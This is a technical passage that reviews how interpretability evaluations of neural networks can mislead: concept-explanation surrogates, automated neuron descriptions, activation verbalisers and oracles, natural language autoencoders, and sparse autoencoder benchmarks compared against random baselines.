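Fitted models can also inflate faithfulness scores for concept-based explanations, which attribute an image classifier's decision to concepts such as "wheel" and "window" rather than to pixels. Each concept is a direction in the activations, with a score for its importance to a class. To check faithfulness, a tester needs a surrogate, a formula or model that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts. The closer the prediction is to the actual output, the more faithful the explanation is supposed to be.

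Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026) that some reported gains in faithfulness came from overly complex surrogates and others from deletion tests. The surrogate for one method, ConceptSHAP, trains a network with about a million parameters to rebuild the classifier's activations from the concepts, then applies the classifier's own final layer. The surrogate for another method, ICE, rebuilds the activations without extra training. Someone who sees only a list of concepts and their importances could do neither calculation, and both surrogates ignore the importances.

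Kumar and Ahuja propose a simpler surrogate, called SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness):

predicted score for a class = Σ importance of concept k × strength of concept k in the image

If "wheel" has importance 3 and strength 2, and "window" has importance 1 and strength 1, the predicted score for "car" is 7. SURF compares the predictions with the classifier's scores for every class, both directly and after converting them to probabilities. The probability error for an image is

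error = ½ · Σ |p(i) − p̂(i)|, summed over all classes i

where p is the classifier's probability and p̂ is the surrogate's. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have nothing in common.

They then tested the faithfulness measures themselves on three explanations of a photograph classifier, knowing how the explanations should rank. The perfect explanation used the weights of the classifier's final layer. The second kept the same concept directions but had random importances, and the worst had random directions as well. The table shows how often each surrogate's top class matched the classifier's, followed by the probability error.

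| Explanation | ConceptSHAP surrogate | ICE surrogate | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.02%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 |
| Random importances | 9.02%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 97.6%, 0.125 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

The ConceptSHAP surrogate gave by far its best score to the completely random explanation, possibly because a million fitted parameters can recover the class from arbitrary directions, just as a probe can recover sentiment from a random network. It probably scored the perfect explanation poorly because training failed, since those concepts contain all the information it needed. With a different training objective, it matched the top class only about 6% of the time for all three explanations. The ICE surrogate doesn't use importances, so it couldn't detect that they were random.

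Only SURF ranked the explanations correctly, but this was partly guaranteed because its formula has the same form as the classifier's final layer, so that layer's own weights must score perfectly. Agreement on the top class also proves little, since random importances reached a 97.5% match even though the probabilities were almost entirely wrong.

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven existing methods, allowing each five concepts per class. On photographs of objects, explanations from ICE matched the classifier's top class 98.9% of the time but had a probability error of 0.628. The best method, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195. They conclude that none of the methods is faithful, but their standard is strict because it requires a handful of concepts to reproduce the scores for every class. On a task of estimating people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's explanations differed from the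 network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, which might be close enough for some purposes.

SURF works only for the final layer, where the output is a weighted sum of the activations. Explaining an earlier layer requires a surrogate that can model the nonlinear steps between that layer and the output, so the tester again has to decide how flexible the surrogate may be. Testers face the same decision when they use flexible alignment maps to match a network's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm.

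## Written descriptions of neurons and activations that pass without describing the model

Probes and surrogates produce numbers, but many newer tools describe the inside of a network in plain English. A large model has too many neurons for people to describe by hand, so researchers have language models write and score the descriptions.

### Simulation and detection

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. They scored each description by simulation:

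1. Show GPT-4 texts on which the neuron fires strongly, and ask for a short description of what it responds to.
2. Give GPT-4 only the description and some further texts, and ask it to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token.
3. Correlate the predictions s with the real activations a:

score = cov(s, a) / (σ(s) · σ(a))

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. Most scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

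Predicting a value for every token is expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed a cheaper test called detection, which they applied to latents (the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary):

1. Collect 100 short texts on which the latent fires, ten from each tenth of its range from weak to strong, and 100 on which it doesn't fire.
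2. Give a language model the description and ask which texts make the latent fire.
3. Count the correct answers, or compute an AUROC from the model's confidence.

Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the strongest activations were too narrow and did worse on weaker ones. A test restricted to the strongest activations would not have shown this.

### A broad description and an easy test

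Suppose a latent fires only on the word "Paris", and a language model describes it as "names of cities". A scorer uses that description to predict which of 200 texts activate the latent. Half contain "Paris", and the other half are random texts without it, of which perhaps two mention another city. The scorer picks all 100 "Paris" texts but also those two, so it gets 198 of 200 right, or 99%.

If 100 texts that mention London, Cairo or Lima replace the random ones, a scorer using the same description picks all 200 and gets 50%, the same as guessing. The description's error matters in practice. If one text in 10,000 mentions Paris and one in 50 mentions some other city, then in a million texts the latent fires on 100, and the description wrongly predicts that it fires on another 20,000. Only about 0.5% of the predicted firings would be correct.

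Simulation has the same weakness. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that each GPT-4 score came from ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. They imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". If a fraction n of texts contain "2001", the chance that the test includes one is

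1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

With n at 0.1%, the test would miss the error about 99.5% of the time.

### Testing descriptions for errors and causal effect

Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they generated sentences containing things that fit the description and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text that made it fire and checked whether that text fit the description.

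The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that matched their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the inputs that made the neurons fire (recall). A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56 and correlated at −0.1 with the original GPT-4 score.

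The low correlation is partly to be expected because every description in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, leaving little variation to correlate. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing, while Bills and colleagues mainly described strong activations. Even so, a score of 0.8 did not mean that the neuron fired on what the description named and on little else.

In their other test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way the descriptions suggest. Suppose a neuron represents years. If an experimenter runs the model on "The year after 2023 is" but gives the neuron the value it has for "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer 2001. Huang and colleagues made swaps like this in tasks such as converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. They chose each group of neurons to swap by the GPT-4 score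 of a relevant description, by how well the neuron's activity tracked the relevant words, or at random.

Neurons chosen by activity had by far the strongest effect. On most tasks, neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones. Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

The descriptions could still be right about when neurons fire, and OpenAI had warned that they did not cover a neuron's effects on later processing. But anyone who used them to decide which neurons to edit would have done about as well by choosing at random. Conversely, a low score can mean that a latent is easier to describe by its effects than by its inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a latent with a detection score of only 0.6 that makes the model produce words related to reputation.

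### Adding and removing correct labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, looked for metrics that can tell a correct description from one that is too broad or too narrow. In their opening example, a neuron fires on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
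| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron fires on pets, the description "animal" gets perfect recall and "dog" gets perfect precision, but only intersection over union ranks "pet" above both. Showing people the inputs that most excite a neuron and asking whether the description fits is perhaps the most common test, but it measures only recall.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two checks. Both start with correct labels, which mark every input that contains the neuron's concept. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the marks to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random marks until there are twice as many, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows the percentage of neurons for which the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1,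 averaged over several vision and language models.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation over a uniform sample, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Correlation failed when half the sample came from the inputs that activate the neuron most, which is how Bills and colleagues had sampled.

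Most of these failures occur because the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on 10 of 10,000 texts, and a description that is too broad fits those 10 and 10 others. The 10 errors are a small fraction of the 9,990 texts on which the neuron doesn't fire, so AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.9995, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons with known concepts, such as those in a classifier's last layer, to see whether right descriptions outscored wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is near 0, correlation scored 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with the strongest-and-random mixture. F1 and IoU, which passed the label tests, scored 0.81, the same as one metric that had failed them. The label tests are better for rejecting metrics than for ranking the rest, and Oikarinen and colleagues present passing them only as a necessary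 condition.

Switching to a metric that passes is hard because latents rarely fire. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical latent fires on less than 0.01% of texts, so a uniform sample of 10,000 texts would contain fewer than one firing text on average. Testers oversample firing texts because a large enough uniform sample would be impractical. An easier fix is to include near misses, such as the London and Cairo texts, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of non-firing texts needs work.

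### One neuron, several meanings

The choice of dataset can also change what a neuron appears to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. In questions from Quora, the sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

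To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixes of neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

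Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours, so they resemble one another regardless of what the direction represents. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the neighbours differ between datasets. Some annotators were also more inclined than others to see patterns. The neurons did carry some meaning, since the frequency of some words rose or fell steadily along the same neuron in all four datasets, but the top ten sentences were a poor way to find such trends.

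Automated scores also depend on which example texts are sampled. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same latents in two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The reliability of detection scores was 0.82 and 0.93 when they only reworded the descriptions, but 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew new example texts from the same corpus. With new texts, the reliability of simulation scores was about zero.

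Average scores hid this instability. The mean detection score on one model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, but the ten highest-scoring latents in two random draws overlapped only about as much as expected by chance. The low reliability could partly mean that the latents differ little in how well their descriptions fit, but even then, a ranking from one draw is no basis for choosing which latents to monitor. A separate problem is that latents from random networks can have similar average scores.

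### Asking one model about another's activations

In activation verbalisation, a researcher runs a target model on some text, inserts its activations into a second language model, the verbaliser, and asks the verbaliser a question such as "What is this person's favourite food?" This avoids searching for individual neurons. In Patchscopes, the verbaliser needs no extra training if it is a copy of the target. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser on examples of activations, questions and answers.

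A verbaliser is useful only if it reveals something that the input text doesn't. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls information privileged if one can get it by inspecting the model's internal state but not by prompting. The researchers began with questions from earlier studies, such as the currency of a named country. As a control, they gave a language model the input text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the control averaged 64% correct, compared with 64% for the verbaliser LIT and 38% for the verbaliser Patchscopes. With Ministral, the figures were 68%, 61% and 27%.

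Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This method matched LIT on several kinds of question, including currencies, where both scored 79%. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the country's name and answering from its own knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, they invented people and trained only the target model on biographies of them. Each person had a country, a favourite food, drink, sport and board game, and a favourite kind of music. There were three versions of the facts. In one, they fitted the stereotypes that a name suggests. In another, Li and colleagues shuffled them among the people, and in the last, both names and facts were made up, so the verbaliser could not have met them. These are the results for country of origin with Llama:

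| Facts taught to the target | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | 36% | 72% | 17% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's fall from 72% to 3% suggests it had been guessing nationality from names. When Li and colleagues gave verbalisers activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, the verbalisers scored higher against the original facts than against the shuffled ones. With made-up facts, both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

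They then reversed the roles, training the verbaliser, but not the target, on the made-up facts. A verbaliser that only reported what the target had learned would score zero, but LIT scored 12 to 45% and Patchscopes 24 to 50%. Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes was marked correct if any of its many outputs was right. Even a lucky guess is a failure here, because it is presented as a reading of the target.

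### Whether the activations held the answer

The zeros are harder to interpret. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that a model knows a fact but does not represent it while processing the words "My name is" and a name, in which case even a perfect verbaliser would find nothing. The paper's target models answered over 80% of open questions about invented people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so they may not have encoded the knowledge robustly.

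Karvonen and colleagues trained verbalisers, which they call activation oracles, on about a million varied examples. On their own version of the shuffled test, accuracy on open-weight models rose from about 5% without training to 14%, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. They also tested the oracles on models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word never appeared in the prompt, so the oracles couldn't have found it by reconstructing the prompt.

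Guessing might still produce a high score, since the secrets were common words such as "gold" and "moon". *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) controls for this by counting how often the descriptions of each fine-tuned model mention the other models' secret words. Such mentions were rare except for "book" and "song". In one set of models, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different secret word, which helps explain the high score on the "book" model.

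Karvonen and colleagues concede that their oracles often guess wrongly without indicating uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the publicly released oracles for one model gave answers too vague to refute, or invented details when pressed. It attributes many apparent successes to paraphrasing nearby text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) therefore adds a test that gives the oracle activations from the same tokens after different earlier passages and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only recovers those tokens should fail. One that passes might still be recovering the earlier passage, so the invented biographies are still needed.

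### Rebuilding the activation from the description

Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, come with a built-in score. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) rescales the similarity between the original and rebuilt activations so that chance scores 0:

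score = (similarity − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

If the similarity is 0.9 and chance gives 0.6, the score is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

The two models train together, so they could develop a private code. If the first mentioned a lighthouse whenever the text was in French, the second could learn that "lighthouse" means French and rebuild the activation well from a false description. Jethani and colleagues' image networks similarly passed on a digit's identity through the position of one pixel. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general point that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about it.

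Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. They score usefulness and unsupported details separately, identifying the latter by checking claims against the text the model was reading. This check detects invented details, but a description that merely paraphrased the text would pass it.

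*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) instead tests whether descriptions help with auditing tasks, such as finding out whether a hint misled the model. Performance on every task improved early in training, but performance on some tasks got worse with longer training.

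## Sparse autoencoder scores that random features also earn

A description can accurately predict when a latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fires even if the latent doesn't help explain the network. Researchers use separate scores to judge the SAEs themselves.

### How an SAE works

Language models seem to represent many more concepts than a layer has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and only a few concepts are active at once. An SAE is meant to recover those directions. Given an activation vector x, it computes

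z = f(W·x + b)

x̂ = Σ zⱼ · dⱼ + c

The encoder produces z, a long list of latent values that are mostly zero. The decoder multiplies each value by that latent's direction dⱼ and adds the results to give the reconstruction x̂. W, b, c and the directions are all learned, originally by minimising

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises large latent values, and λ sets the balance between them.

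Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly by setting the first two latents to 3 and 4, with a penalty of 7λ, or by setting the third to 5, with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the third latent. Researchers use this penalty in the hope that a compact solution is also the one the network uses.

Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest latents for each input, while BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries.

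Researchers describe an SAE by its L0, the average number of active latents per input, and by its explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

This is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, adds scores meant to show whether the latents are meaningful. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) compares SAEs on five SAEBench scores and gives typical readings of several.

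- **Explained variance** and the model's remaining accuracy at predicting the next token show how faithful the reconstruction is.
- **Sparse probing** trains a probe on only a few latents, often just one. High accuracy suggests that the SAE has concentrated a concept in those latents.
- **Autointerp**, which scores written descriptions of latents, is supposed to show that the latents stand for understandable concepts.
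- **RAVEL** edits latents to change one fact and leave others alone. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** and **spurious correlation removal (SCR)** remove latents to see whether they isolate particular concepts.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues tested these readings by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

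1. the trained model;
2. the model as it was before training;
3. the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance;
4. the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place;
5. a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that "dog" looked different every time it appeared.

They scored descriptions with fuzzing, a variant of autointerp in which a language model sees marked tokens and judges whether the marks fit the description. On the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The random networks' explained variance was also much closer to the trained network's than the control's was.

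The gap between trained and random networks was larger in small models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which autointerp distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones, so the failure isn't universal.

The scores are high partly because a random network gives a word much the same activations each time it appears, so an SAE can find easily described latents for single words, such as "trainers" and "papers". In the control, fresh noise removes this consistency and the scores collapse.

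Random layers may preserve sparse structure already in the text. If x = D·z, where z is a sparse list of features, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives W·x = (W·D)·z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse features. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make some inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues don't settle which effect matters more in language models.

The entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens did separate trained networks from random ones. This entropy is low if a latent fires on a single word. In trained models, it rose in later layers, and some latents fired on many different words but still had accurate descriptions. Latents in random networks mostly fired on only one or a few tokens. High entropy doesn't show that a latent is meaningful, since the noise control had high entropy too, but the measure revealed a difference that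 the average autointerp score did not.

An SAE can also have a good average score even when the latents an analyst sees most often are poor. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, note that the usual average weights every latent equally, although a few supply a disproportionate share of the activation. In the median SAE they studied, the ten most frequently firing latents, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The latents that contributed most were also less interpretable and more redundant than the rest.

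### Good reconstruction without the right features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested explained variance on artificial data whose true directions they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct dictionary size and L0. To measure recovery, they compared each true direction with the closest one in the SAE's dictionary, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

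When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE has found a rare feature, such as one for deception.

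Real activations can distort explained variance even more. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few extremely large activations put most of the variance along a single direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance, then

total unexplained share = w · (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) · (unexplained share elsewhere)

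SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction's share of the variance, w, was about 0.999. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction.

The same direction also disrupts rankings of latents by importance, meaning how much the model's predictions suffer when a latent is removed. An SAE can rebuild the vector (8, 0) from one latent with direction (1, 0) set to 8, or from two with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each set to 5. The second components of the two latents cancel, so removing one latent leaves the other's uncancelled. This can damage the model's predictions and make the removed latent look important. TopK doesn't penalise large values, so training doesn't favour the single latent, and different runs settle on different combinations. In five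 of the affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50.

Delisle and Tan fixed much of this by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. In affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, but across the whole dictionary only 44–68% recurred. The two Gemma models they tested, where the direction was less dominant, didn't have the ranking problem.

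### Freezing parts of the SAE at random

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, keeping a trained network and restricting what the SAE could learn. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay random, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so each latent responds to a random mixture of activations. Only its threshold and the decoder can change.
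- **Soft-frozen decoder:** everything trains, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They reported that the baselines matched fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 on autointerp, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing with RAVEL. But these figures come from different baselines. The sparse probing figure belongs to the frozen decoder and the other two to the soft-frozen decoder. The full results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B are less even:

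| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Saying that the baselines "match" the trained SAE overstates these results, because no single baseline matched it on everything and the two with strictly frozen parts did clearly worse at causal editing. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

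The baselines still scored close to the trained SAE. Guessing gives 0.50 on the probing test, so the trained SAE scored 0.221 above chance and the frozen decoder scored 0.192 above it, or 87% as much. A probing score of 0.69 is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful directions.

### Whether the trained parts explain the result

One objection is that these baselines aren't fully random, because training still shapes the rest of the SAE. The frozen-decoder baseline, for example, has a trained encoder, which may have learned when meaningful concepts occur.

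*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports two relevant tests. The first shuffled the decoder's directions among the latents of a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and left the encoder unchanged. The second used an SAE with entirely random weights and set its threshold so that about as many latents fired as in the original. In the table, "113-dataset probing" refers to sae-probes, a larger version of sparse probing, and TPP and SCR each remove ten latents.

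| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| 113-dataset probing | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder didn't affect probing or autointerp, because both use only the encoder's output. This supports the objection for those two scores, since freezing the decoder can't directly lower them and the frozen decoder's good results may be due to a well-trained encoder. The frozen encoder is a fairer baseline here, and it did worse. Its gain over chance in one-latent probing was 0.138, about 62% of the trained SAE's, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on autointerp.

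The entirely random SAE scored lower than the baselines on every metric, so the baselines' trained parts do matter. But its scores of about 0.74 on the probing tests and 0.69 on autointerp would look respectable to someone who didn't know how well random weights can score. The network's activations already contain a lot of information, so even a random mixture of them will correlate with some concepts.

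Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of the soft-frozen decoder's directions being able to reach any given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But they count a feature as reachable only if it lies within the permitted range itself. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach about 0.6 with a feature unrelated to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore have learned a good deal about real features.

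Korznikov and colleagues also tested a stricter limit, requiring a similarity of 0.95 with the random start, which caps the match with an unrelated feature at about 0.31. Causal editing fell only to 0.681, compared with 0.720 for the trained SAE, while probing fell to 0.637. Nearly random directions can evidently support good causal editing when the encoder is free to adapt, though strictly random ones did much worse. High scores therefore don't require well-aligned directions, but these baselines don't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing.

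### How TPP and SCR work

Chanin audited six SAEBench evaluations, including TPP and SCR. TPP asks whether an SAE keeps related concepts apart. It uses biographies of people in four professions:

1. Train a probe to recognise each profession.
2. Choose one profession, say nurse, and find the N latents whose removal most damages its probe.
3. Set those latents to zero and measure the accuracy of all four probes.
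4. Subtract the average fall in the other three probes from the fall in the nurse probe, and average the result over the choice of profession.

If the nurse probe loses 30 percentage points and the others lose an average of 5, the score for nurses is 0.25.

SCR starts with a deliberately biased probe. Suppose all the doctors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women. The probe can then tell doctors from nurses by gender, and it will make mistakes on a balanced test. The tester removes the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the damage this repairs:

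SCR = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

The unbiased accuracy comes from a probe trained on balanced data. If removal raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and the unbiased probe reaches 90%, SCR is 15/30, or 0.5.

### The minimum reliable difference

Every SAEBench score depends partly on chance, such as which latents or examples the test happens to sample. To measure this, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation s of the five scores gives the smallest difference between two SAEs that deserves attention:

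1. Suppose two SAEs are equally good, and repeated scores of each have a true standard deviation of σ. The difference between one score for each then has a standard deviation of σ√2.
2. Nobody knows σ exactly, so s stands in for it. With five runs, the right reference is a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which puts 95% of results within 2.776 standard deviations of zero.
3. The minimum reliable difference is therefore 2.776 × √2 × s, or about 3.93s.

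If σ were known exactly, the multiplier would be 1.96 × √2, or 2.77. It is larger because σ is estimated from only five runs.

| Score | Mean | s | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113-dataset probing, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
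| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

If two SAEs score 0.800 and 0.805 on 113-dataset probing, the 0.005 gap could be luck because it is below 0.008, while a gap of 0.02 would be convincing. On SCR with 500 latents removed, even scores of 0.35 and 0.42 are too close to show which SAE is better. In one check, Chanin got an average of 0.302 on that version of SCR for an SAE whose published score was 0.344. If those scores had come from two different SAEs, someone might have reported the difference as an improvement.

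The 0.03 autointerp gap between trained and soft-frozen SAEs is also uncertain and could easily be noise. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents in a single run. When Chanin used 200 latents on a different SAE, the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.010.

Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. For S runs of each, the formula is

minimum reliable difference = t · s · √(2/S), with t taken at 2S − 2 degrees of freedom

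This gives about 2.27s for three runs and 1.46s for five. Chanin prints smaller multipliers, 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula.

The threshold covers only the noise in scoring two particular SAEs. Comparing two designs also requires allowing for random variation between training runs. Chanin trained four close variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starts each. On several scores, including SCR with ten latents removed and one-latent sparse probing, a different variant scored best in each of the three sets of runs. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence. Four of these measured reconstruction, two came from the 113-dataset probing suite, and one was RAVEL.

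### Scores that fall as the SAE learns

A quality score should generally rise as an SAE trains. Chanin followed four SAEs over 1.5 billion tokens, and both TPP and SCR fell for all four when the test removed 50 or more latents. At the usual setting of ten latents, SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over the whole run, both declines exceed the minimum reliable difference of 0.031.

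A falling TPP score could be accurate, because longer training could make concepts harder to separate even as the reconstruction improves. But TPP mostly rose with training when the test removed ten latents or fewer, so whether training seemed to help or harm depended on the number removed.

Chanin checked this on artificial data whose true features were known. The data contained 16,384 features, some arranged in hierarchies, with a few very common and most rare. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and measured how closely their directions matched the true ones. He also built a perfect SAE, whose latents were the 4,096 most common features and fired exactly when those features were present.

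When ten latents were removed, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though it contained the features used in every SCR task. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the match with the true directions. For a good score, this correlation should be close to 1.

| Score | 10 latents removed | 100 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
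| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
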